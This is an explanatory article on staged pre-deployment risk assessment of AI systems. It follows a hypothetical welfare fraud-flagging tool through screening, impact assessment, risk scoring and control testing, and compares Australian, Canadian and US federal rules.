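# Staged risk assessment of AI systems before deployment: screening, impact assessment, risk assessment and control evaluation

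## What each stage of assessment establishes

Staged risk assessment is a procedure organisations use to decide whether to put an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use. Staff study the proposed system in steps, and a named official then approves or refuses it based on their findings. Government agencies, companies that buy or build AI tools, and the developers of the most capable models all follow some version of this procedure. The steps and their names vary, but the work has four parts: an initial risk screening, an impact assessment, a detailed risk assessment and a control evaluation.

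An official deciding whether to approve an AI system must know how closely it has been examined, because a thin file can mean either a harmless system or a careless review. The official must also know whom the system could help or hurt, which failures are likely and how bad they would be, and whether the measures meant to contain those failures work.

| Stage | Question | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
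| Initial risk screening | How much study does this proposed use need? | A route: little further work, or the full set of assessments |
| Impact assessment | Who may benefit or suffer harm, and in what way? | A record of the people and groups at stake and the effects on them |
| Detailed risk assessment | What exactly could go wrong, how likely is it, how severe, and what will the organisation do about it? | Rated risks, chosen controls and an estimate of the risk that will remain |
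| Control evaluation | Do the controls work? | Measured performance, which replaces the estimate |

A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as human review, access limits, a filter or a shutdown procedure. Deployment means putting the system into real use.

A hypothetical case shows how the stages differ. A welfare agency proposes a tool that reads benefit claims and flags those that look fraudulent or mistaken. A flag stops the payment unless a caseworker reviews and clears the claim. Some flagged claims will be valid, and an agency official must decide whether to deploy the tool.

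### The standards, and the trouble with names

Much of the common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards. Three of their joint standards matter most here. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts a general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. The newest is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It is guidance, and organisations do not need certification against it, as the law firm CMS points out in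 its summary for company lawyers, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*.

The three standards connect at one point. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the effects of its AI systems on people, to assess risks, and to consider the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment. Annexes to ISO/IEC 42005 map its advice onto the other two standards. Otherwise the sequence is loose. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, the order of its requirements does not imply an order of work. The case for doing the stages in sequence therefore depends on what each stage needs from the others.

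None of these standards uses the four stage names in the table, and hardly anyone else uses them consistently. Different governments call the first stage screening, triage or a threshold assessment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a comparable step in its framework, deciding how much risk management a use needs. In a crosswalk, NIST matches that step to the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on risk assessment and treatment, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no separate clause for screening.

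A document may also cover more or fewer stages of assessment than its title suggests. The table of contents in Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) includes a rating of inherent risk and a threshold outcome, which belong to risk rating and screening. New Zealand's statistics office publishes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit that, according to AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments*, contains both a threshold assessment and a longer questionnaire for higher-risk cases. A document filed as a completed "impact assessment" may therefore have only its screening section filled in, so an official has to check its contents to see which stages were done.

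### Initial risk screening

Screening happens at intake, when someone first registers a proposed AI use with the people who oversee it. It requires only a brief description of the purpose, the data, the degree of automation and the people who will rely on the output. The team that wants the system usually provides this information, and governance staff check it. The result is a decision about how closely to study the proposed use.

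That decision needs a threshold. The January 2025 ISO/IEC final draft of the impact assessment standard has two terms for uses that should attract attention. A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. A restricted use is one that laws, internal policies or contracts constrain. The categories overlap but are not the same. A contract might forbid a company to put a client's documents into a translation tool, which makes that use restricted even if it would do nobody much harm. The benefits tool is sensitive regardless of any contract.

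Under the same draft, an organisation that reserves full impact assessments for "high-risk" systems should write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers the full assessment. The draft also allows the triage to take the form of a shorter impact assessment, which is one reason the names of the stages overlap. CMS lists legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art as considerations for setting the thresholds, and adds that the organisation should record what happens when a use crosses one, such as escalation or extra review. ISO/IEC 42001 has more concrete triggers: how critical the purpose is, how complex and automated the system is, how sensitive the data are, and any significant change in these.

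The benefits tool easily crosses the threshold, so the agency sends the proposal on for full assessment. A flag can stop somebody's income, and ISO/IEC 42001 lists effects on a person's legal position or life opportunities first among the things for organisations to consider.

A low screening result shows only that the answers crossed no threshold. Nobody has tested anything yet, and the answers come from people with a reason to want the project approved. For example, if the agency's team had described the flag as advisory because a caseworker makes the final decision, the tool might have qualified for the short route on a form that asks about automated decisions. The description would have been honest, but it would have depended entirely on whether the caseworkers' review has any effect, which no one knows at intake.

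### Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system may benefit or harm people, groups and society. The team works from the screening result, a fuller account of the system and its data, the setting where it will run, and a list of the people with a stake in it. The assessment covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which is use the developer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

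No single specialist can do this well. The ISO/IEC draft suggests involving staff from research and development, marketing, security and operations, as well as lawyers and labour representatives. ISO/IEC 23894 supports consulting people outside the organisation too, because those affected by an automated decision can help define what fairness means in that setting and spot bias in how the system works. ISO/IEC 42001 recommends consulting experts, including users, where the team lacks knowledge of an affected group. It identifies children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers as groups with particular needs for protection.

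The output is a record, which ISO/IEC 42001 suggests should contain the system's positive and negative effects, its predictable failures and the measures against them, the demographic groups to which it applies, and the role of humans in overseeing it. For the benefits tool, the record might show that taxpayers gain if the agency pays fewer false claims, and that honest claimants gain if caseworkers spend less time on routine files. Claimants with irregular earnings stand to lose, because their files deviate from the usual patterns that the system uses to assess claims. So do people who share an address with other claimants, and people who cannot easily telephone the agency to contest a decision. A stopped payment can mean missed rent. The record would also list the caseworkers, whose job changes from judging claims to reviewing the system's flags.

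All of these findings can go out of date. The ISO/IEC draft lists the changes that should prompt reassessment: changes in the intended use or users, in the system's data, complexity or performance, in the operating environment, and in the surrounding law, contracts and policies. It advises redoing both the impact assessment and the risk assessment before making the change. If the welfare agency built its tool for housing benefit and wants to extend it to disability benefit, the existing assessments cover the wrong claimants, so the agency has to redo them before extending the tool.

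The record does not show how often a harm will occur. The agency now knows that people with irregular earnings may wrongly lose payments, but not whether this will happen to ten of them or ten thousand. The record also leaves out any group that the people doing the assessment did not think of, and a reader cannot tell from the record that the group is missing.

### Harm to people and risk to objectives

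Impact assessment and risk assessment have different starting points, so an impact assessment is not just the first part of a risk assessment. ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the risks are those an organisation faces. ISO/IEC 23894 uses the same definition but warns that other standards use "risk" only for bad outcomes, and that this difference often causes confusion.

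Under this definition, the risk from the benefits tool depends on the agency's objective, which is to cut overpayments. When the tool wrongly stops a valid claim of £600, the agency keeps the money until the claimant appeals, and some claimants never will. Measured against that objective, the error barely registers and may even count as a small success, although the claimant has lost the rent money. The agency's risk assessment will include this harm only if the agency also counts lawful and fair treatment among its objectives, or if a rule requires it to count effects on outsiders directly.

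The risk assessment clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves, and suggests drawing on the impact assessment to do so. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the EU AI Act's high-risk class covers systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers the same harms, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

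*Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the UK trade association techUK, says that impact assessments identify foreseeable effects and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. This is roughly right, but the standards do not keep to it. ISO/IEC 42001 lists likelihood, acceptance decisions and mitigation among the possible elements of an impact assessment. A more reliable distinction is whose loss is at stake. An organisation that accepts a risk to its own budget bears any loss itself, but when it accepts a risk to claimants, they bear the loss. An official should be able to see from the file which kind of decision has been signed off.

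### Detailed risk assessment

The detailed risk assessment turns "claimants may lose payments wrongly" into a specific, quantified failure. Its inputs are the impact record, the technical documents, early test results, and the organisation's risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The clause list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) gives the order of work. The team identifies what is of value, the sources of risk, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. It then assesses how severe and how likely the consequences are, compares the result with the criteria, and chooses a treatment.

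The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), assigns risk assessment to a mixed team of data scientists, security staff, lawyers, subject experts and users, working under an AI governance officer. Senior leaders set the risk appetite (the amount of risk the organisation will tolerate), and the board approves it. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means a probability under 5%, and a 5 means over 80%. The team then decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to another party or accept it.

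At the welfare agency, the team runs the tool on past claims and estimates that it will flag 2,000 valid claims a year. The team decides to limit the risk by having caseworkers review the flagged claims. It assumes, from experience with other paperwork, that reviewers will catch 90% of these errors and release the payments. That would leave 200 people a year who lose a payment they were owed.

The toolkit's scoring works badly for this case. On the impact scale, a delay of more than 24 hours for a service user rates 5, while a cost to the citizen of less than £1,000 rates 1. The toolkit lets a team weight the outcomes or take the higher score, and this example uses the higher score, 5. The likelihood score depends on how the team defines the event. If the event is "at least one valid claim stops this year", it is almost certain, and the risk scores 25. It still scores 25 after caseworkers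 have cut the number of wrongly stopped claims from 2,000 to 200. If instead the event is "a given claim stops wrongly", and the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, the probability before review is 2% and the risk scores 5. The same failure can therefore rank at the top of the risk register or near the bottom, depending on the definition. Scores are useful for ranking a long list of unlike risks, but for a harm that recurs many times a year, the official also needs the number of cases.

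Risk assessment produces a set of rated risks, a list of controls with reasons for choosing them, a plan for putting them in place, and an estimate of the risk that will remain. ISO/IEC 42001 calls the list of controls a statement of applicability, and the organisation must justify each inclusion and exclusion. The statement records what the organisation intends to do, so it can be complete and well argued even when caseworkers are confirming every flag without reviewing it.

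### Inherent risk, residual risk and risk acceptance

Two numbers have now appeared for the same failure. Inherent risk is the level of risk before new controls, here 2,000 wrongful stops a year. Residual risk is the level that remains once controls are in place, here 200. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk*, a guide for the state's own managers, pictures water passing through a filter, with inherent risk above, the controls as the filter, and a smaller pool of residual risk below. For the benefits tool the filter has a simple formula, where *c* is the share of wrongful flags that reviewers catch:

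wrongful stops per year = 2,000 × (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.9, the answer is 200. The 2,000 comes from the tool's error rate, for which past claims gave the agency some evidence, but the value of *c* came from a guess about people.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the level of risk under standard operating conditions, including existing baseline controls but not new ones. This is sensible because few organisations could describe their work without any safeguards. But suppose the welfare agency's caseworkers already review every stopped claim under its ordinary procedures. Their review is then a baseline control, and the team may report an inherent risk of 200. That figure was meant to describe the risk before controls, but it now includes the 90% assumption, which a reader of the file can no longer see. The Digital Transformation Agency's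 guidance offers some protection by telling assessors to document their key assumptions and to choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree.

In an earlier Australian pilot, assessors following the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* were to consider how existing or planned controls affected the likelihood and consequence of each risk, so a safeguard that did not yet exist could lower the rating. Estimates of controls can also affect who reviews a project. The WA Government AI assurance framework sends a project to Western Australia's AI advisory board if its residual risk after mitigations is mid-range or higher, or if it meets certain funding or cost conditions. A low-cost project outside the funding scheme may therefore avoid the board through an optimistic estimate of a control's strength.

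In risk acceptance, a named official takes ownership of the estimate by signing a decision that the residual risk is tolerable. ISO 31073 defines acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the designated management to approve both the treatment plan and the residual risks. The welfare agency official who accepts 200 wrongful stops bases that decision on an estimated number that nobody has observed. ISO 31073 also notes that residual risk can contain risks no one has identified, so the official may be accepting more risk than even a well-measured figure shows.

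### Control evaluation

Control evaluation means testing whether controls are well designed and whether they work in practice. A review of flagged claims is badly designed if caseworkers see only the tool's score and not the claim file, because even a diligent caseworker could not then tell a wrongful flag from a correct one. A well-designed review can still fail in practice if caseworkers have only ninety seconds per claim or have learned that the tool is usually right.

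The practice of checking whether controls work is much older than AI. US law requires federal agencies to establish internal controls over their money and operations and to report every year on whether those controls are effective. The White House budget office restated this duty in its March 2026 revision of Circular A-123 (OMB, 2026). ISO 31073 and ISO/IEC 42001 both note, in defining a control, that it may not always have the intended or assumed effect. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to verify that their risk treatment is effective and, if it is not, to review it and update the plan. Under its guidance on testing, the evaluation plan should cover how to check whether the people who make decisions from an AI system's outputs can adequately interpret them, which bears directly on the benefits tool.

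The evaluator starts with the list of controls and the performance assumed for each in the risk assessment. It helps if the evaluator did not design the controls and does not report to the project team. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal auditors to be objective and impartial, but it does not apply that requirement to every test of a control. The evaluation produces a measured result for each control, a list of defects and a corrected figure for residual risk.

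At the welfare agency, evaluators plant claims they know to be valid among the flagged files, which is one of several ways to test controls. The caseworkers, who aren't told the correct answers, catch 60% of them. With that catch rate, the formula gives 800 valid claims wrongly stopped each year, four times the number in the risk assessment. Neither the tool nor the caseworkers had changed. The residual risk was 800 all along, but the risk assessment used an assumed catch rate instead of a measured one.

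The measured figure also changes what the agency can sensibly do next. Suppose the official would have tolerated at most 200 wrongful stops. Adding a second, independent reviewer who also catches 60% would leave 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 320. That is still too many, and two people looking at the same flag on the same screen are unlikely to be independent. If review stays at 60%, the tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 500 valid claims a year. The agency could also redesign the review and test it again. It would not have considered any of these options if it had relied on the untested 90% figure.

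Testing also has limits. If the evaluators planted 100 claims and the caseworkers cleared 60, the true clearance rate could be from about 50% to 70% by chance alone, which would mean roughly 600 to 1,000 wrongful stops. Caseworkers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than they will in a busy month. Performance can drift after approval, and the CDDO toolkit warns that treatments may become less effective as systems and conditions change. Evaluators also test only the listed controls against the listed failures. If the risk assessment covered wrongful stops but not delays, even caseworkers who made no errors would not help a claimant whose valid payment sits in the review queue for three weeks.

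ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide whether to test the caseworkers before release. It places management's acceptance of residual risk in its clause on planning and the verification of risk treatment in its clause on operation. It also tells organisations to set requirements that a system must meet before release, which can include passed tests and management sign-offs. The welfare agency could therefore conform to the standard even if its official accepted the risk of 200 wrongful stops in March and learned about the other 600 only in June.

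## The case for screening first and assessing in proportion to risk

The welfare agency needed planted files, evaluators and a lot of caseworker time to uncover those 600 extra wrongful stops. That effort is easy to justify for a tool that can stop somebody's income, but few organisations could repeat it for every AI feature their staff want to use. One common view is that, because reviewers are scarce, an organisation should ask a few questions about every proposed use, study in depth only those that could do real harm, and let the rest go ahead under its ordinary rules.

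Suppose staff propose 200 uses of AI a year, ten of which could seriously hurt someone. The governance team has 400 working days, and a full assessment takes 20. Fully assessing every use would take 4,000 days, so the team must either let a queue build up or spend two days on each proposal, which is too long for a grammar checker and much too short for a benefits tool. If the team instead screens every proposal in half a day, it spends 100 days and has 300 left for 15 full assessments, enough to cover all ten dangerous uses and five false alarms.

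Several Australian governments make similar arguments. New South Wales replaced what its Office for AI called lengthy, subjective self-assessments with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the change could cut evaluation from days to under half an hour. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* calls for assessment in proportion to the risk in the business process and the type of AI involved. At the federal level, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information* predicts that incidental uses, such as grammar checks and AI features in internet searches, will keep growing. The federal policy excludes them for that reason. If agencies had to assess each one fully, the backlog would grow every year.

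If the team in the example overlooks one of the ten dangerous uses during screening, that use goes live after half a day of attention instead of the two days it would have had if the team had treated every use alike. The case for screening first therefore depends on how rarely screening misses a dangerous use, and it helps if screeners lean towards sending too many uses forward.

The two kinds of error also differ in cost. An unnecessary full assessment of the benefits tool wastes 20 days of work, worth perhaps £8,000. Skipping a necessary one could lead to 600 additional wrongful stops costing about £600 each, or £360,000 a year. On those figures, a full assessment is worth doing even if it has only a one-in-45 chance of preventing the loss. The calculation changes once the team has filled its 15 places, because each further referral then displaces another assessment. A cautious screening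 rule can therefore use up the time it was meant to save.

### Australia: the worst rating decides

Australia's federal government put this view into a policy that it updated on 1 December 2025, after trying an earlier version of the assessment tool with 21 volunteer agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes the tool, says in its *AI use case impact assessment* that agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses of AI and until 30 April 2027 to deal with the AI they already use.

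Agencies screen twice. During the design phase, they first check whether the policy covers the proposed use at all. It does if any one of these is true:

- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions.
- The public may deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
- Its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified data.
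- The Digital Transformation Agency has directed agencies to treat the use as an elevated risk.

The benefits tool meets at least three of these criteria. It would still fail this check if its flag were called advisory, because it uses personal data whatever the caseworkers do. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies to think carefully about uses in certain areas, including recruitment, policing, health and education, although these uses are not automatically high-risk.

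An agency can adopt a use that falls outside the criteria if it follows existing rules, such as those on privacy and security. It has to check again if the use changes materially. For uses within the policy, the Digital Transformation Agency also wants agencies to watch for changes they did not make, such as a vendor's update, and suggests using contracts to require vendors to report them. This matters for ordinary office software because a supplier can add an AI feature long after the agency bought it.

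The second check is a rating of inherent risk. The tool has twelve parts, and for a use within the policy the team starts with the first four. In the third part it rates eight categories of risk, such as unfair discrimination or reduced access to government services. For each category the team judges how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps with the second judgement. For access to services, a brief inconvenience with no actual barrier is insignificant, while a limited and reversible loss of access is minor. The team then looks up the combination in a matrix. An earlier matrix, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, shows how this works:

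| Likelihood of the harm | Consequences rated low | Consequences rated medium | Consequences rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | None | Insignificant or minor | Moderate and worse |
| Likely | None | Insignificant to moderate | Major or severe |
| Possible | Insignificant | Minor or moderate | Major or severe |
| Unlikely | Insignificant or minor | Moderate or major | Severe |
| Rare | Insignificant to moderate | Major or severe | None |

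Five levels of likelihood and five of consequence make 25 combinations, and only six of them are rated low risk. A severe harm is rated above low even if it is very rare, as is an almost certain harm even if it is trivial.

The definition of the event matters even more here than it did for the British toolkit's scores. Suppose the team considers a wrongly stopped payment a moderate harm. If the event is that this happens to somebody during the year, it is almost certain, so the rating is high and the tool goes to a full assessment. If the event is that it happens to a particular claim, the chance is 2%, which the team might call rare. The rating is then low, and the process could end there.

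The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) instructs teams to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which would settle the matter if someone on the team noticed that there were two readings. The highest of the eight ratings then becomes the rating for the whole use, so seven low ratings cannot offset a high one. This is sensible when harms fall on different people, because good data security does not help a claimant who suffers discrimination.

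These rules also send many harmless uses on to further assessment. Suppose a harmless use has a 90% chance of a low rating in each of the eight categories. If the ratings were independent, 57% of such uses would get at least one higher rating and need more work. Real ratings probably rise and fall together, which would make this share smaller. Even so, an agency that follows the rules should expect to do more full assessments than it has dangerous uses.

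If all eight ratings are low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment there, and an approving officer decides whether to agree. If any rating is medium or high, the team can complete the remaining eight parts of the assessment tool, change the scope or function of the use until every rating is low, or drop the proposal. Changing the design may be the easiest option. For example, the welfare agency could limit the benefits tool to sorting claims for caseworkers and remove its ability to stop payments. The team would still have to rate the remaining risks, including the chance that flagged claimants wait longer for their money.

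If a use is rated high risk, the agency must report it to its accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed mitigations and the residual risks. A designated board or senior executive must govern the use. The agency itself makes the decision to deploy. It must then report the use to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, the agency need only consider whether a board or senior executive should be involved. These duties all depend on inherent risk, so a team cannot avoid them by promising better controls.

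Before deployment, the policy requires the agency to finalise the assessment and apply any risk treatments it has agreed, but it does not require the system to pass a test. The guidance encourages teams to set acceptance criteria, which are specific and verifiable conditions under which a harm counts as adequately controlled, and to write up the test results. A team that has not yet tested its system can outline what its test plans should consider. That makes sense at the design stage, when the assessment starts and there may be nothing to test. Under these rules, though, the welfare agency could assign caseworkers to review flags, describe a plan to measure how many errors they catch, and deploy the system before anyone had carried out the plan.

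### Canada: points decide the requirements

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the systems it covers. The questionnaire converts their answers into points. Despite its name, it serves largely as an initial risk screening, because the result determines what else the department has to do.

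The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that give an officer a score or a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. One of its examples is examining a financial transaction to estimate the probability of fraud, which is close to what the benefits tool does. Unlike the Australian policy, the directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. It is narrower in other ways. For example, it excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites, whereas the Australian policy can cover a system just because it interacts directly with the public.

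The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026. The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They produce the mitigation score. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The two scores combine as follows:

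- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four impact levels. An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the requirements for each level. The directive's 2023 text named no approver for the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed adding one in November 2024, and the government amended the directive in June 2025. The amendments strengthened senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table's entries on human involvement and approval come from the November 2024 proposal, and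 those on expert review come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Impact level | Score | Expert review before launch | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to none | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
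| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must publish its final questionnaire before launch. From Level II up, it must also analyse how the effects differ between groups of people and explain its reasons to any client it denies a benefit or service. Under the 2024 proposal, at Levels III and IV, staff need recurring training. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for a waiver, once the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request.

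Suppose the benefits tool scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% threshold and takes 15% off the raw score. This lowers the score to about 79 points, or 47%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the tool would keep its full 93 points and stay at Level III. Any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II in the same way.

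Dropping from Level III to Level II would let the agency allow a flag from this tool to stop a payment on its own, whereas at Level III a human must make the final decision. The deputy head would also no longer have to approve the system. The department would have qualified for the lower level by reporting that it had consulted people, kept audit trails and set up a way to appeal, among other measures. These are worthwhile, but most of them do little for a claimant in the first week after a payment stops.

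Questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and whether a decision is reversible, carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31% and land in Level II, "moderate impact". A real system that did so much damage would pick up points in other areas too, but adding scores together still lets harmless answers dilute a serious one. The Australian rule about the highest rating prevents this.

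The two governments also differ in how they treat questions a team cannot answer. In Canada, the team selects the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the welfare agency did not know whether a vendor's model used protected characteristics, not knowing would lower its score. An Australian team in the same position would choose the higher rating.

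The Canadian procedure has ways to catch such errors. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to confirm that the result describes the system they built. Expert reviewers must check the answers before reviewing anything else, and they should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The Government of Canada advises departments to allow enough time for this review, for example one to three months. Reviewers also look at evidence of testing. A major problem often leads to substantial changes before launch, although the reviewers' report has no pass mark and goes to the assistant deputy minister for consideration.

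Projects at Level I do not get this review. If a team understates its project's risk enough to score Level I, the project therefore also misses the expert review that would have corrected the score. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, warns that self-assessment scores can create new risks through errors and misreading. Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the tool at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments vary in quality. Many early ones came from IT departments, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may not be equipped to complete them.

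The 15% deduction is at least not automatic. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one machine learning project, completed under an earlier version of the questionnaire, show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, so the project earned no deduction. A deduction would not have changed the project's requirements, because it was at Level I either way.

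### Seven questions without a score

The Australian Government's National AI Centre offers businesses a much lighter screening tool, the *AI screening questions*, which consists of seven questions about a planned use, with no points and no automatic result. A "yes" to any of them means the use may need stricter controls, such as more approvals or tighter limits on who can make decisions. An AI system that handles customer complaints and refunds by itself would need more attention than a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings.

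The questions are voluntary and come before a company writes a business case or spends any money. Asking them this early helps because managers can easily drop a bad idea before they sign a contract. Once they have paid for a year's licence, they have a reason to find the risks acceptable. The questions also produce no score, so companies cannot aim just below a threshold, such as the one at 51% in Canada.

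The drawback is that a "yes" doesn't oblige anyone to act. Two companies could give identical answers, and one might do a full risk assessment while the other just reminds staff to be careful. The Australian Government calls the questionnaire a first step and not a replacement for a full risk assessment, but each company decides for itself whether to do one. That may be adequate for a restaurant, but it would be a poor arrangement for the welfare agency, whose claimants need to know that a "yes" leads to more scrutiny whoever is in charge.

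### Whether screening should count controls

Canada lets reported controls lower the result that determines further requirements. Australia did something similar in its 2024 pilot, but teams there now rate risk before any new controls. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's pilot, a team could avoid a full assessment by amending the scope, function or risk controls of a use to bring its ratings down to low. The current guidance mentions only scope and function as ways to do this.

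There is a fair argument for counting controls. One version of the benefits tool might show caseworkers the whole claim file and let claimants appeal within a day, while another shows caseworkers only a score and appeals take months. The first is very likely safer, yet both could get the same inherent rating and the same amount of scrutiny. A team that designed good safeguards from the start may reasonably feel it deserves some credit. Spending reviewers' time on well-controlled systems also seems wasteful, since the reason for screening was that reviewers are scarce.

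Nobody has tested the safeguards at this point, and a rating that relies on them can prevent anyone from doing so. For example, a team assessing a smaller tool that summarises medical letters for caseworkers might rate the risk of a wrong summary as medium, then lower it to low after promising that staff will compare every summary with the original letter. Under the pilot rules, the assessment could end there, without the full assessment in which somebody might have asked whether busy staff really reread the letters.

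Changes to scope and function are safer to count because they usually leave the agency with fewer safeguards to rely on. If the benefits tool has no technical means of stopping a payment, the agency does not need a caseworker to catch its mistakes. The distinction between a function and a control is not always clear, because a team could describe the caseworker's review as part of the tool's function. One test is whether the safeguard still works when nobody is paying attention. By that test, removing the tool's access to the payment system is a change in function, and the caseworker's review is a control. The Australian approach still has a gap, because teams may count baseline controls.

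Canada limits the credit it gives for controls. A department gets none below 80%, and the 15% deduction can lower a project by one level at most. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the extra safeguards that the directive requires at a given level do not reduce that level. If they did, a Level III project could meet its requirements, fall to Level II and no longer have to meet them. But the questionnaire does not fully follow this rule. For example, it gives points for having a recourse process, which the directive requires at every level.

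A department must also be ready to provide documents supporting its answers on request. Documents can prove that an appeals process exists, but they are weak evidence of whether claimants manage to use it. The scope guide advises departments to test the mitigation measures that address the risks in their early assessments, but the scoring method does not require those tests before a safeguard receives its points.

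The Australian rule is the better of the two for deciding how closely to study a system, because an untested control should not reduce the scrutiny that would test it. The rule creates some extra work on systems that turn out to be well protected, but agencies can limit that work by keeping the full assessment short where the evidence is already good. Controls should count later, when an official decides whether to accept the residual risk, because their effects can be measured by then. Canada could adopt most of this approach and keep its scoring by allowing the deduction only on the second questionnaire and only for tested measures. The benefits tool would then stay at Level III, with a human deciding each case, until the department could show how well its safeguards worked.

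## What United States and European Union rules require before deployment

Australia and Canada use screening mainly to decide how much further work a proposal needs. The United States and the European Union also sort AI uses first, but their rules are more specific about what must be done before a serious use can begin. Before a US federal agency uses "high-impact" AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. In the EU, the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems will share a longer series of steps, most of which become compulsory only in December 2027.

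Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the US rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21. It binds almost every federal executive agency, including independent regulators, but does not bind private companies or give the public new rights. It does not cover AI in national security systems or software that follows only human-written rules, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to put the required practices in place.

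### Which federal uses are high-impact

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
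- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and classified information

The wording is "a principal basis", so an output can be one of several principal bases for a decision. The AI may therefore still belong to the class even if the official also had other reasons.

The memorandum also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include hiring, medical diagnosis, risk scores in law enforcement and the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone. One category, government benefits, explicitly covers fraud detection and decisions about continued eligibility. If the welfare agency were a US federal agency, its benefits tool would therefore be presumed high-impact.

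To remove the tool from the high-impact category, an official would have to explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior post that every agency must fill, why the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. The high-impact label stays if the team does nothing, so, unlike in Canada, not knowing the answer cannot lower the rating.

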